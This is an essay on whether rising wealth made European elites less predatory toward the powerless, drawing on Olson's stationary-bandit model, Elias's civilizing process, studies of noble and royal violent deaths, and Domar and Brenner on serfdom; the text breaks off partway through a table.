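# Has growing wealth made elites less predatory toward the powerless?

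## What would it mean for elites to become less predatory, and why might wealth do it?

Philosophers, historians and economists have argued since the eighteenth century over whether rising wealth makes powerful people treat weak people better. Western Europe and North America have become many times richer since the Middle Ages. In that time their nobles came to kill less often, their governments abolished slavery, and their taxpayers began to fund pensions, schools and medical care. But these societies also ran workhouses for the poor, conquered colonies, and sterilised people whom officials judged unfit.

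There are two competing explanations for why elites came to treat the powerless better. One is that wealth itself changed how elites behave, because rich rulers have less desire to take from others or more sympathy for them. The other is that ordinary people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, rebels and voters, gained ways to make elites suffer for mistreating them, and elites changed their behaviour in response. Both explanations predict much the same for a prosperous democracy whose rulers need their citizens. They differ on how a rich elite would treat people it does not need, a group that could become very large if AI made most human labour unnecessary.

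### Terms

An elite is the small group that controls a society's force, law or main sources of income, such as the warlords who divided much of China among their armies in the 1920s.

The powerless are people who can neither reward an elite for good treatment nor punish it for bad treatment. A newborn left at a foundling hospital is powerless. Few adults are that powerless, because even an enslaved field hand can work slowly, run away or burn a barn. Powerlessness is therefore a matter of degree, and the word as used here describes the extreme.

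Predation means using superior power to take people's goods, labour, freedom, bodies or lives without their consent, as a planter does when he forces captives to cut sugar cane. Neglect means withholding help without taking anything, as when a landlord lets a beggar starve outside a full granary. An elite can give up predation and continue to neglect people, so evidence about one is not enough to judge the other.

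People have leverage over an elite when they can harm its interests if it mistreats them, for example by revolting, voting against it, or withholding their labour, taxes or military service. Dockworkers who can close a port by staying at home have leverage over its owners.

Elites might become less predatory because they no longer want to take from the powerless, or because they still want to but no longer gain from it. Peasants may be treated equally well in both cases, so their treatment doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference appears only when taking becomes easier or less risky, because elites who still want to take will then start again.

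### Four ways growth might restrain an elite

As a society grows richer, its elite may have enough and want less, trade may become more profitable for them than plunder, comfort may widen their sympathies, and the people under them may become too valuable to waste. Only the last of these depends on the leverage those people have. The others change the elite's wants, feelings or alternatives, so they could protect even someone who can neither benefit nor threaten the elite.

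The argument from having enough is that each additional coin is worth less than the last. A baron with a thousand fields gains much less from seizing another than a baron with only one does, but the trouble and danger of seizing it are about the same. The Scottish philosopher David Hume disagreed in *Of Refinement in the Arts*. He argued that people judge a pleasure by comparison with what they are used to, so a courtier who buys champagne is as greedy for money as a porter who buys bacon and brandy. The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, added that a ruler's spending isn't limited to what he can personally eat, wear or live in. Versailles was expensive, but Olson argued that the larger costs of autocrats come from their appetite for military power, international prestige and territory. So wealth may well satisfy the desire for food and clothing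 without satisfying people who compete with one another for rank.

The idea that trade drives out plunder is called *doux commerce*, French for "gentle commerce". The French jurist Montesquieu gave its best-known statement in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), where he held that gentle manners and commerce are found together almost everywhere. His reasons were that commerce wears down prejudice by spreading knowledge of other nations' customs, and that two nations that trade come to need each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling.

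The economist Albert Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, traced how the idea that commerce softens manners became conventional wisdom by the mid-eighteenth century. The historian William Robertson repeated Montesquieu almost word for word in 1769, and Thomas Paine called commerce a pacific system in 1792. Hirschman found these writers vague about how the softening would happen. The most detailed account he found was in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard argued that traders' credit depends on the good opinion of present and future partners, so traders learn to be prudent, honest and reserved, or at least to look it. Montesquieu and the economist James Steuart also expected expanding markets to curb the arbitrary acts of kings.

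Part of this overlaps with leverage, because a trading partner can refuse to trade. A merchant who treats such a partner well isn't necessarily gentle. The distinctive claim of *doux commerce* is that a lord who lives well from trade will stop raiding even villages that have nothing to sell.

Montesquieu himself supplied evidence against the optimistic version. He thought trade gives people a sense of exact justice, which is opposed both to robbery and to the virtues that lead people to set their own interest aside. In countries moved only by commerce, he wrote with Holland in mind, people do even the smallest acts of humanity only for money. In the terms set out above, he expected less predation and more neglect. But he thought trade made predation worse in Poland, where lords oppressed their peasants in order to export more grain and buy foreign luxuries. Without foreign trade, he reasoned,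 the lords would have had more grain than they could use and would have left it to the peasants.

Commerce also included the trade in people. The introduction to *Commerce and Its Discontents*, a study of French economic thought, describes a prize-winning ode to commerce by a poet named Douin that breaks off midway to call the slave trade odious. The book concludes that French writers of the time had a more varied view of commerce than the *doux commerce* thesis allows. Hirschman compared the thesis with its opposite, the claim that markets use up the honesty and trust they depend on. English conservatives made a similar claim in the 1730s, Marx and Engels made it in the 1840s, and the economist Fred Hirsch revived it in 1976. Hirschman noticed that the two traditions had developed at length with almost no contact.

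Hume gave the classic case for widening sympathy. As the arts advance, people move to cities, join clubs and talk to one another, and he thought these habits were bound to make them more humane. Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people who grow up amid violence and injustice keep some sense that such conduct is wrong, but lose all sense of how terrible it is and come to see it as the way of the world. On this view, a richer and more orderly society would raise people who are shocked by cruelty. The sociologist Norbert Elias later built a much fuller theory of how European manners softened.

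The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, agreed that manners had softened but disputed the cause. His main evidence was letters by Madame de Sévigné, a cultivated noblewoman, about the suppression of a 1675 tax revolt in Brittany. She told her daughter that soldiers had emptied a whole street in Rennes, that old men, children and women who had just given birth were wandering in tears outside the town, and that anyone who sheltered them faced death. The authorities had broken a fiddler on the wheel and displayed his quarters at the four corners of the town. She then turned to the lovely weather, and in a later letter joked that a hanging now seemed a refreshment. Tocqueville insisted that she was not cruel, since she loved her children and was kind to her servants, but that she had no clear idea of suffering in anyone below her own rank.

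Wealth and refinement had therefore not been enough, and Tocqueville concluded that sympathy follows equality, because people feel readily only for those they take to be like themselves. He took the United States as proof, since men there who punished their fellow citizens more mildly than any other nation did were almost unmoved by their slaves' suffering. The comparison is strong because the country and its level of civilisation are the same in both cases. But he also reported that distinctions of rank had no place in American political life. The people Americans treated gently were their political equals as well as their social ones, so his evidence can't show whether Americans were gentle out of sympathy or because those people had the political power to resist mistreatment.

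Hume's essay also includes the remaining mechanism, self-interest, in its praise of refinement. He wrote that knowledge of government makes rulers milder, partly because it teaches them that severity drives subjects to rebel. A ruler who learns this can become milder to avoid a rebellion, even if he feels no more compassion for his subjects.

### The stationary bandit

Olson turned that calculation into a model. He began with a puzzle from a book about the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang. Feng taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit whose army robbed a district and moved on. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, whereas a stationary bandit, who robs the same people every year, does better if they have something worth taxing next year. The stationary bandit therefore gains by taking only a part,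 keeping other thieves out, and forbidding the killing and maiming of people who pay him.

A simple version shows where the restraint comes from. Suppose that a country would produce Y if nobody taxed it, and that people work less as the tax rate t rises, so that output is Y(1 − t). The ruler's revenue is the rate times the output:

R = t × Y(1 − t) = Y(t − t²)

Revenue peaks where its derivative, Y(1 − 2t), equals zero, which is at t = 1/2. A ruler who wants only revenue takes half.

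Now give the ruler a share s of whatever income remains after tax, perhaps because he owns farms and workshops himself. After-tax income is (1 − t) × Y(1 − t), or Y(1 − t)², so he maximises

Y[t − t² + s(1 − t)²]

The derivative is Y[1 − 2t − 2s(1 − t)]. Setting it to zero gives

t = (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s))

With s = 0.2 this is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent. With s = 0.5 the numerator is zero, so the ruler takes nothing. The table shows the results for Y = 100.

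| Ruler's share of after-tax income | Tax rate he chooses | Output | Tax he collects | His total income | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5 | 23.4 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The bottom row is easy to check by hand. If there is no tax yet, the first unit of tax reduces after-tax income by about two units. The ruler collects one, and people no longer produce the other. A ruler who owns half of after-tax income loses about one unit to gain one, so he has no reason to start taxing.

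Olson used the same reasoning to compare dictators with democratic majorities. A majority controls taxes but also earns income in the market, so it loses more than a dictator when output falls, and it therefore takes less. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), Martin McGuire and Olson proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself.

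The ruler holds back because his subjects produce less when he takes more, not out of kindness. If higher taxes did not reduce output, he would take all of it. If a subject produced nothing, the ruler would lose nothing by letting that subject die.

In the model, growth alone does not change the tax rate, because the formula for the rate does not contain Y. If Y doubles, a ruler who wants only revenue collects twice as much and still takes half. He does lose more by killing or maiming a subject, because each subject's life is worth more to him. The tax rate falls if the ruler acquires a larger stake in what his subjects keep, or if they become better at hiding their goods, slowing their work or leaving. For instance, if output fell as Y(1 − t)², the rate that brings in the most revenue would drop from a half to a third.

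People can therefore be valuable to an elite without having leverage over it. Olson observed that hunting and gathering bands had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough to support both himself and his guards. Farming raised productivity, which made people worth protecting but also worth enslaving. Which happened depended on whether an elite could get the work out of them by force.

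Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state". He wrote that a stationary bandit is more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle than a wolf hunting elk. The comparison captures the difference between order and anarchy. But ranchers do not ask their cattle for consent, and they send them to slaughter when it is profitable, so a definition of predation based on consent has to cover the rancher as well as the wolf.

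The model also assumes that the ruler is calculating and expects to rule for a long time. Olson conceded that an autocrat who expects to fall soon gains by confiscating any asset worth more today than the tax it would yield in his remaining time. In the extreme case, he behaves like a roving bandit. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, disputes that rulers are calculating, arguing that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits but did not resemble profit-maximisers. *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023*, a post on a personal blog, objects that Olson's majority taxes everyone at one rate, while a real majority could strip a minority of everything. A dictator cannot dispossess all his farmers, because he needs people to work the land, but a million and one farmers could dispossess a million others and work the extra acres themselves.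 People in Olson's model are protected because the ruler needs them in particular, so a minority whose work others can do has no such protection, even in a democracy.

### Why the European record is hard to read

In most of European history, wealth and the leverage of ordinary people rose together, and Hume explained why. Where people live only by farming, he wrote, society splits into landowners, who become petty tyrants, and dependants "fitted for slavery and subjection". Commerce makes the peasants richer and more independent and moves property to tradesmen and merchants, who want equal laws to protect it. He attributed the influence of the House of Commons to this shift. If he was right, growth made elites less predatory at least partly by giving the people beneath them more power, and the better treatment of people in richer countries cannot show whether wealth alone would have had the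 same effect. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether economic growth or organised labour built the welfare state.

The way round it is to look for places where wealth and leverage came apart.

| | The group has leverage | The group has little or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor society** | Wealth explanation: harsh treatment. Leverage explanation: restraint. | Both: harsh treatment. |
| **Rich society** | Both: restraint. | Wealth explanation: restraint. Leverage explanation: harsh treatment. |

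Cases in the top right and bottom left fit either explanation, so they do little to help us choose between them. The most informative cases are in the bottom right, where a society was rich but some group in it, such as paupers, colonial subjects or asylum inmates, had almost nothing to bargain with. Poor societies where labour was scarce, in the top left, provide a second check.

The wealth explanation would gain support if powerless groups fared better as their society grew richer, before they had votes, bargaining power or arms, and if the elite gave up something substantial to make this happen. The kind of improvement would also matter. Satiation or commerce could lead an elite to stop robbing people but still neglect them, whereas an elite that spends its own money on people who can do nothing for it shows something more like sympathy. The leverage explanation would gain support if a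 group's treatment changed with its leverage while wealth stayed the same, improving when labour grew scarce or the group gained the vote, and worsening again once the elite no longer needed the group.

Two things can make the test harder to interpret. First, wealth pays for the means of predation as well as the comforts that might discourage it. A rich state can afford gunboats, police and large asylums, so if it treats the weak more harshly, that may reflect a greater ability to act rather than a change in what its elite wants. Second, powerless people sometimes have allies with some power. When voters who have never met a slave force a government to act against slavery, the government is responding to the voters' leverage, but the voters are acting out of sympathy for the slaves, so such a case counts partly for each side.

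## Did European nobles become less violent because they grew richer?

In 1300 a European nobleman usually kept armed men, used them in his quarrels and expected to lead them in battle. By 1700 his descendants were more likely to be landlords, officers or courtiers under a king who forbade private war. Europe also grew richer over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that wealth made elites gentler.

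The sociologist Norbert Elias's *The Civilizing Process*, published in German in 1939, gives the best-known explanation of why European nobles became less violent. In his account, wealth mattered mainly because it made kings strong enough to control their nobles.

### From warriors to courtiers

Elias began by reading guides to good behaviour from the thirteenth to the eighteenth centuries, and found that Europeans had become more easily ashamed of their bodies and of violence (Linklater and Mennell, 2010, *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process*). He then looked for changes in power over the same period that might explain this.

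His explanation starts with money. An early medieval king had little cash, so he rewarded his warriors with land. A warrior with land could feed his own followers and then defy the king. As trade grew and coins spread, kings began to collect taxes in money and hire soldiers for wages. If a hired soldier disobeyed, the king could stop his pay without losing any land.

Lords then used soldiers to collect taxes and used the taxes to hire more soldiers. A lord who defeated his neighbours also took over their revenues, which made him harder to beat in the next war. Over several centuries, one ruler in each territory came to control both armed force and taxation. Elias called this the monopoly mechanism. Elwell stresses in *Norbert Elias* that people who no longer had to fear attack or confiscation at any moment could plan ahead and put off pleasures.

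Nobles who could not beat the king had to compete for his favour. French nobles made their last great armed attempt at independence in the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653. *From Week 3*, the University of Oregon's course notes on another of Elias's books, describes how Louis XIV then used his court against them by handing out incomes and honours there. Nobles had to attend to receive them, and keeping up appearances was so expensive that it made them even more dependent on him.

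Courtiers could lose a pension for drawing a sword over an insult, and might gain one by hiding their anger and studying their rivals. Elias thought that people who had to control themselves like this for long enough came to do it automatically, and that other classes then copied the court's habits.

Elias also named markets as a cause, because they make each person depend on more people for a living, which gives them more to lose from an outburst. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) notes in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* that on this point Elias mostly adopted the Enlightenment belief that commerce restrains violence.

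In the theory, growth therefore works through markets, much as Montesquieu expected, and through taxes, which pay for an army that nobles cannot defeat. A nobleman restrained by that army may want as much as his grandfather did and feel no more pity for his peasants, but he behaves better because the king has leverage over him. The peasants gain only if the king has his own reasons to protect them, such as the taxes they pay in Olson's model of the stationary bandit.

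Elias believed that fear of the king eventually turned into real self-restraint. If he was right, nobles from long-pacified countries should have stayed restrained even where nobody could punish them.

### How often nobles and kings died violently

*Longevity and the Rise of the West*, a working paper by the economic historian Neil Cummins (2014), measures the change using family trees that the Mormon church had put online. It covers 121,524 adults from noble families, which Cummins narrowed to 115,650 people born between 800 and 1800 for the published version. The trees often give a date of death but not a cause, so he had to infer who had died in battle.

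Cummins identified probable violent deaths with the mathematics of shared birthdays. If 30 people die in a year on random days, there is about a 70 percent chance that two of them die on the same date, but only about a 3 percent chance that three do. When far more nobles died on one day than chance would produce, the most likely reason is a battle. For instance, the tree of European royal and noble houses has 148 exactly dated deaths in 1513, and 88 of them fell on 9 September, when an English army destroyed a Scottish one at Flodden. In 1415, 83 of 154 fell on 25 October, the day of Agincourt. Cummins classed deaths on the same date as probably violent when a cluster that large had less than a 50 percent chance of arising at random, given the year's total.

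By this measure, about 30 percent of noble men died in battle before 1550 and fewer than 5 percent afterward. The share had stayed near 30 percent for some six centuries, and most of the fall came between 1500 and 1600. When Cummins applied the method to women as a check, he found far fewer apparent battle deaths and no trend over time. Some of those deaths were accidents, such as the sinking of the *White Ship* in 1120. Plague can also bunch deaths together, but it was still common in the sixteenth century, so it would have hidden a fall in battle deaths rather than created one.

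The medieval figure is probably too high. The method needs an exact date of death, and chroniclers were more likely to record one when a nobleman died in battle than when he died in bed. Better record-keeping after 1500 would then lower the figure somewhat even if violence had not declined. The method also misses killings in private quarrels, so it measures war better than feuding. Still, the drop is very large, and it closely matches the demographer Thomas Hollingsworth's older count of violent deaths in English ducal families.

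This could happen without nobles becoming peaceful. Kings came to rely on infantry and artillery, and the cavalry in which nobles had served lost importance. Noblemen became officers who commanded from behind the lines. They still had a taste for military life, and in the wars of religion after 1500 they pursued their feuds much as before.

Kings also became less likely to be murdered. Eisner traced the fates of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. His university, Cambridge, reports that about 22 percent died violently, including in accidents and battles, and that murder accounted for 15 percent of all deaths. That is about one murder for every hundred years of rule, a higher rate than in the most violent places today. The killer most often wanted the throne. In 969, for example, the Byzantine empress Theophano and the general John Tzimiskes killed her husband, Nikephoros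 II, in his bedroom, and John became emperor. Such murders became very uncommon after the sixteenth century.

The historian Sverre Bagge puts the main decline earlier. According to EncycloReader, he found that subjects in western Christian kingdoms killed 21.8 percent of monarchs between 600 and 1200, but 6 percent between 1200 and 1800. Bagge credits clearer rules of succession. Once everyone knew who would inherit, only the heir and his supporters stood to gain from killing the king. This explanation does not require nobles to have become richer or kinder.

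### Did wealth come first?

If wealth made nobles less violent, it should have risen before or while the violence fell. The Industrial Revolution came about two centuries too late to explain the fall in battle deaths. English wages rose earlier, after the Black Death of 1348, but nobles kept dying in battle at the old rate. Wages then declined in the sixteenth century, just as battle deaths dropped. Wages are an imperfect guide to nobles' wealth, because they measure the income of workers, and landlords can do well when wages are low. But medieval nobles had always been rich by the standards of their time. If having enough stopped people from fighting for more, the great families should have become less violent long before 1500.

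Baten, Keywood and Wamser (2021), in *Territorial State Capacity and Elite Violence from the 6th to the 19th century*, compared the effects of income and state strength directly. They calculated the share of 4,066 rulers between 500 and 1900 who were murdered or died in suspicious circumstances, excluding deaths in battle. They measured state strength by the percentage by which a state's territory grew or shrank in a century, reasoning that a state has to raise men and resources to hold land. The share of rulers killed averaged 17 percent, and an increase of one standard deviation in state strength was associated with a fall of about 5.5 percentage points. For income, they used the growth of towns and, as a guide to harvests, temperature. Neither had a statistically significant relation to the killing of rulers.

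This fits Elias's theory better than the idea of contented elites, but it is far from proof. Towns are a rough guide to income, especially in the early centuries. The murder of a king could also cause a state to lose territory, and Baten and colleagues leave open which caused which.

Their dates are also a problem for Elias. They found the relation mainly between the tenth and fifteenth centuries, when rulers still depended more on gathering warriors and horses than on collecting silver. English taxes were 10 to 20 grams of silver per person around 1500, while British taxes were more than 200 in 1790. Hired armies may explain why French nobles submitted to Louis XIV, but they can't explain much of the safety kings had gained by 1400.

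Peace may also have helped make Europe rich. Keywood and Baten (2021), in *Elite violence and elite numeracy in Europe from 500 to 1900 CE*, concluded that violence among elites held back their numeracy, and that higher violence in Eastern Europe helped the West pull ahead economically. If they are right, wealthy countries had less violent elites partly because lower violence had helped those countries grow.

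### What nobles did to people below them

All these figures count members of the elite as victims, usually of one another. A king could stop his nobles from killing each other and still let them beat their servants. Historians have to look at nobles as offenders to learn how they treated their inferiors.

The fullest medieval evidence comes from Venice. The historian Guido Ruggiero identified the rank of more than 1,600 people whom the courts there dealt with for violent offences between 1324 and 1406, and Eisner reports his results.

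| Group | Share of population | Share of assault cases | Share of rape cases | Share of murder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobles | 4% | 22% | 20% | 4% |
| Merchants, professionals and officials | 10% | 11% | 8% | 9% |
| Workers and artisans | 75% | 61% | 65% | 70% |
| Vagabonds and beggars | 8% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Relative to their numbers, nobles appeared in assault cases almost seven times as often as workers, and in rape cases almost six times as often. Eisner adds that upper-class Venetians seem to have attacked people of lower standing more often than the other way round.

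Ruggiero warned that the courts probably never heard about much of the violence among the poor, which would inflate the nobles' share. The murder figures support him, because a killing is harder to overlook than a beating, and nobles committed murder roughly in proportion to their share of the population. But servants had little to gain from accusing noblemen, so the courts must have missed some noble violence too.

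Venice was a rich trading city, and many of its nobles were merchants. Baten and colleagues place it among the states with few killings of rulers in this period. Its nobles seem to have kept the peace among the powerful while remaining dangerous to people beneath them. This is strong evidence against the view that commerce teaches elites to be gentle with everyone, since that view implies that Venetian nobles should have been among the gentlest in Europe. The evidence comes from a single city, however.

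Other medieval records also show elites committing serious crimes. One historian examined the cases of 521 people banished from thirteenth-century Bologna for major crimes, and found that 10 percent were nobles or city magistrates, whom the popular government called "rapacious wolves". In a small rural area of fourteenth-century England, the historian Barbara Hanawalt found that the local oligarchy had committed about a third of the recorded homicides. She thought high-status people had more rights and goods to quarrel over, and no reliable state to settle their quarrels.

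Elites in northern Europe appear to have withdrawn from violence from the sixteenth century onwards. In Amsterdam, wealthy churchgoers gave it up after about 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. Further south the change came later. Sardinian authorities recorded 51 homicides by nobles between 1767 and 1789. The island had about 6,000 nobles, so their rate was 37 homicides a year per 100,000, about the same as for the whole population. Sardinia was poor, but its government also could not suppress the island's many bandits and blood feuds, so either poverty or weak government could explain the nobles' violence.

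The Auvergne, a mountainous region of France, helps to separate the effect of wealth from that of a strong state, because it was very poor but belonged to a strong kingdom. Its upper classes largely stopped using violence during the eighteenth century, as they came to value merit and competence above honour and military virtues. Evidently a region did not have to become rich before its upper classes became less violent.

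Eisner suggests that elites gave up violence faster than everyone else as Europe became more peaceful, but he admits that only a few scattered studies support this. Court records also list only what the law treated as crime. A lord who whipped a serf or made him work without pay was often within his rights, as was a judge who ordered torture. Nobles could therefore disappear from the criminal records while still taking as much from their peasants as their ancestors had.

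### Pinker and the dispute over homicide

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought Elias to a much wider audience in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run. His main evidence includes a tenfold to fiftyfold fall in European homicide since the late Middle Ages, which he, like Elias, explained by the growth of centralised kingdoms and commerce. He also compared societies with and without states. In his figures, which Baten and colleagues cite, 27 stateless societies had more than 500 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, while Germany in the early twentieth century had 144, including deaths from the world wars and the Holocaust.

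The long homicide series comes largely from Eisner's work. In 1981 the criminologist Ted Robert Gurr drew a curve through about thirty English estimates, falling from about 20 homicides per 100,000 people in the Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Eisner collected roughly 390 estimates from more than ninety publications and found a similar decline across Europe. The decline began earliest in the north-west, and by the nineteenth century the rich, urban regions had the lowest rates. That pattern fits the wealth explanation, but those regions also had some of the strongest states.

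Historians who later reviewed Eisner's database found that many of the medieval estimates were very weak. Some sources list victims and others suspects, and England has no usable records between about 1350 and 1559. The historian Carl Hammer had six years of records for Oxford, a town of about 6,000 people, but dropped the two years with the fewest killings, which he took to be incomplete. He estimated 110 homicides per 100,000 people. Martin Schüßler calculated rates between 20 and 65 for Nuremberg after leaving out every year without a recorded killing. When the critics put back the years in which the city had recorded other crimes but no killings, the average fell to 7.5.

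Population figures are just as uncertain. Older estimates put Hertfordshire's population in the late sixteenth century at about 12,000, but newer ones put it at 58,000, which lowers the county's early seventeenth-century homicide rate from 17.4 to 3.6. Comparisons with modern rates are also difficult because modern doctors would have saved many of the people who died of stab wounds and infections.

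The Dutch historian Pieter Spierenburg (2001), a follower of Elias, had answered an earlier version of these complaints in *Violence and the civilizing process*. He denied that historians simply choose the highest number. He rejected a report of 28,715 homicides in Corsica over 32 years, which would have meant some 600 to 750 a year per 100,000 people. He considered official inspections of dead bodies the best source. But he had also argued elsewhere that low early figures from court records prove nothing, whereas high ones indicate a trend, and historians who follow that rule are likely to find a decline whether or not there was one.

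The evidence is much better for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when homicide seems to have fallen in well-documented cities such as London, Amsterdam, Stockholm and Frankfurt. The size of any earlier fall is unknown. Homicide also did not keep falling wherever the economy grew. The historian Peter King found that it rose, sometimes sharply, in the industrial centres of northern England, Wales and Scotland during the first half of the nineteenth century.

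These objections hardly weaken Cummins or the studies of murdered kings. Neither needs an estimate of a town's population, because family trees and lists of rulers supply both the total number of people and the number who died violently. But Pinker's graph mainly measures how often equals killed each other, and even a perfect homicide series would show little about how elites treated the powerless. Most killings grew out of fights between men, often of similar rank, and taverns were a common setting. Women made up only about 7 percent of victims between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries.

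### Violence abroad and violence by the state

Some critics argue that Europe's states became peaceful at home by turning violence against foreigners or concentrating it in the government's hands, since a king who disarmed his nobles still had an army.

Baten and colleagues give evidence that violence moved outward. After the Norman Conquest, Britain fought most of its wars with other states on foreign soil, and between the fifteenth and late nineteenth centuries France fought many of its wars in Germany and other neighbouring countries. The strongest states thus spared their own people and elites much of the killing, and people elsewhere suffered it instead. European armies later used the same advantage in colonial conquest.

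The upward movement is harder for Elias's followers to answer. Delmotte and Majastre discuss the political theorist John Keane's criticism that Elias saw the danger almost entirely in wars between states. Elias insisted that states were destructive when they fought and colonised, but generally treated them as good for peace within their borders. He seldom considered that a government with a monopoly of force might endanger its own civilians.

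Linklater and Mennell reply that Elias's theory dealt from the beginning with the rivalry of European states for power and security, as well as with life inside a single country, and that his later work covered war and genocide. They add that he set out to explain why Europeans thought themselves more civilised than others, without endorsing the belief. *The Theory of the Civilizing Process and Its Discontents*, by the sociologist Johan Goudsblom (1994), lists among the main objections that the theory treats history as moving towards a goal. Spierenburg calls this a misreading and cites Corsica, where blood feuds and banditry continued through most of the nineteenth century, as proof that the decline in violence was neither universal nor steady.

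These answers show that Elias took war seriously, but they leave open the problem of the state's violence against its own subjects. His courtiers learned restraint because they depended on one another and on a king who could ruin them. A peasant had no such power over the king's soldiers. The monopoly of force replaced the many small predators around him with a single stationary bandit of the kind Olson described.

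## Are workers treated better when elites need their labour?

A medieval peasant could not fight the king's soldiers, but the king and his nobles lived on what peasants grew. If elites spare the people they need, peasants should have fared best when labour was scarce. The Black Death offers a test of this because, from 1347, it killed between a third and a half of Europe's people but left the fields, barns and ploughs intact.

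Many of the survivors were serfs, who held land from a lord, usually owed him unpaid work in return, and could not leave without his permission. English lords responded to the shortage of workers with laws. A royal ordinance of 1349 required landless people under sixty to accept work at pre-plague wages, and set prison as the penalty for leaving before their term was up. In the Statute of Labourers of 1351, Parliament added maximum rates of pay for particular trades. Wages rose anyway, and by about 1500 serfdom had nearly vanished from England, although Parliament never abolished it.

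By contrast, lords east of the river Elbe, in Prussia, Poland, Bohemia and Russia, tied peasants more firmly to the land and demanded more work from them between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. Historians call this the second serfdom. Labour was scarce there too, so scarcity alone can't explain what happened in England.

*Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) recounts how the historian Michael Postan explained the English case by the alternatives open to serfs. Before the plague, a growing population had filled the land, and a serf who disliked his lord's terms had nowhere better to go. Afterwards, he could slip away to an empty farm on another manor or to a workshop in a town.

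### Domar on free land and unfree peasants

The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that a scarcity of labour makes peasants worth owning. Suppose a family can grow ten sacks of grain on land that anyone may take. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer at least ten sacks, which leaves him nothing. If the government forbids the family to move, and the family can survive on four sacks, he can take the other six.

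Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had few idle landlords. Western Europe in 1300 had idle landlords and increasingly free peasants, because land was so crowded that people paid high rents for it. Russia had open land and a government determined to support a landowning class, and its peasants lost their freedom.

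Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in about half of the years between 1492 and 1595. It could not pay so many soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates instead. But an estate was worth little without people to work it, and from 1552 Moscow's conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants fled there in large numbers. The great magnates attracted many of those who remained by offering protection and privileges. The lesser landowners could not match these offers and pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. When Ivan the Terrible broke the magnates' power, the peasants lost the only powerful people who gained from their freedom to move.

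Domar also explained how serfdom might end without landlords becoming kinder. As the population grows, land becomes scarce and wages fall towards subsistence. A free labourer then costs hardly more than a serf and needs less guarding, so landlords lose little by freeing their serfs and can live on rent. Peasants freed because their labour has become cheap remain poor.

A society can grow richer without its slave owners gaining any reason to free their slaves. Domar accepted that free workers might become much more productive than slaves, but pointed out that an owner cares about what he has left after paying wages or upkeep. Suppose a slave produces 10 and costs 3 to keep, while a free worker produces 14 and earns 9. The owner makes 7 from the slave and would make only 5 from the free worker, so he keeps the slave. Technology and capital tend to raise the free worker's output, but they also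 tend to raise his wage, so they do not necessarily make free labour more profitable than slavery.

Domar acknowledged that England after the Black Death fitted his argument worst. The argument implied that English lords had good reason to restore serfdom, and he had no satisfactory economic explanation for their failure to do so. He considered whether they had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but the figures on wool exports did not support this. He fell back on a political explanation. The plague had probably struck some estates harder than others, so lords who had lost most of their tenants wanted peasants to be able to move, while lords who had lost few did not. Because the lords were divided, they could not press the king for strict enforcement.

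### Brenner's reply

The historian Robert Brenner (1976), in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, argued that the balance of strength between lords and peasants determined whether serfdom survived. Population fell in both England and eastern Europe, yet serfdom decayed in England and hardened in eastern Europe, so he concluded that neither scarcity nor abundance of labour could be the cause. He argued again in *The Brenner Debate* (1985) that the same trends in population and trade had produced widely different results under different class structures.

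His evidence came partly from comparing villages on either side of the Elbe. In western Germany, peasants had managed common fields together for centuries and had won the right to run many of their own affairs, which gave them practice in resisting a lord. East of the Elbe, lords and their agents had planned many of the villages during a later wave of settlement, and peasant institutions were weaker. When lords in both regions tried to take more from a smaller population, the western villages were better able to stop them.

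This explains the contrast that Domar could not, but the argument can easily become circular. If historians infer the strength of English peasants only from the end of serfdom, that strength can't explain why serfdom ended. The village institutions are better evidence because they existed beforehand. The English revolt of 1381 is harder to interpret. The rebels demanded an end to serfdom, and the government crushed them and withdrew its promises, but serfdom continued to decline. Brenner's supporters can point to countless smaller refusals to pay or work, and Postan's can point to the vacant farms that made refusing safe by giving peasants somewhere else to go. Both the refusals and the vacant farms were probably necessary.

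### Why scarcity can push either way

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which Domar and Postan can both be right. An employer offers a worker a reward for good results, and also decides how much to spend on guards, dogs, friendly judges and other means of force. A worker who refuses the offer can leave for his outside option, worth u, but the employer's force does him harm equal to g, so he ends up with u − g.

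Force therefore lets the employer promise a smaller reward. The saving matters most when the worker works hard, because he then succeeds more often and the employer has to pay the reward more often. An employer who wants more effort will thus also use more force. How much effort he wants depends largely on the gap

P × x − u

where x is what successful work produces, P is its price and u is what the worker could earn elsewhere. A higher price widens the gap and encourages coercion, as Domar expected. A better outside option narrows it and discourages coercion, as Postan expected.

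A plague leaves fewer workers to produce grain, so the price of grain rises. The remaining workers also get better offers from towns and other employers. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same shortage can have opposite effects on how workers are treated.

| | Value of the worker's output | What he could earn elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 20 | 12 | 8 |
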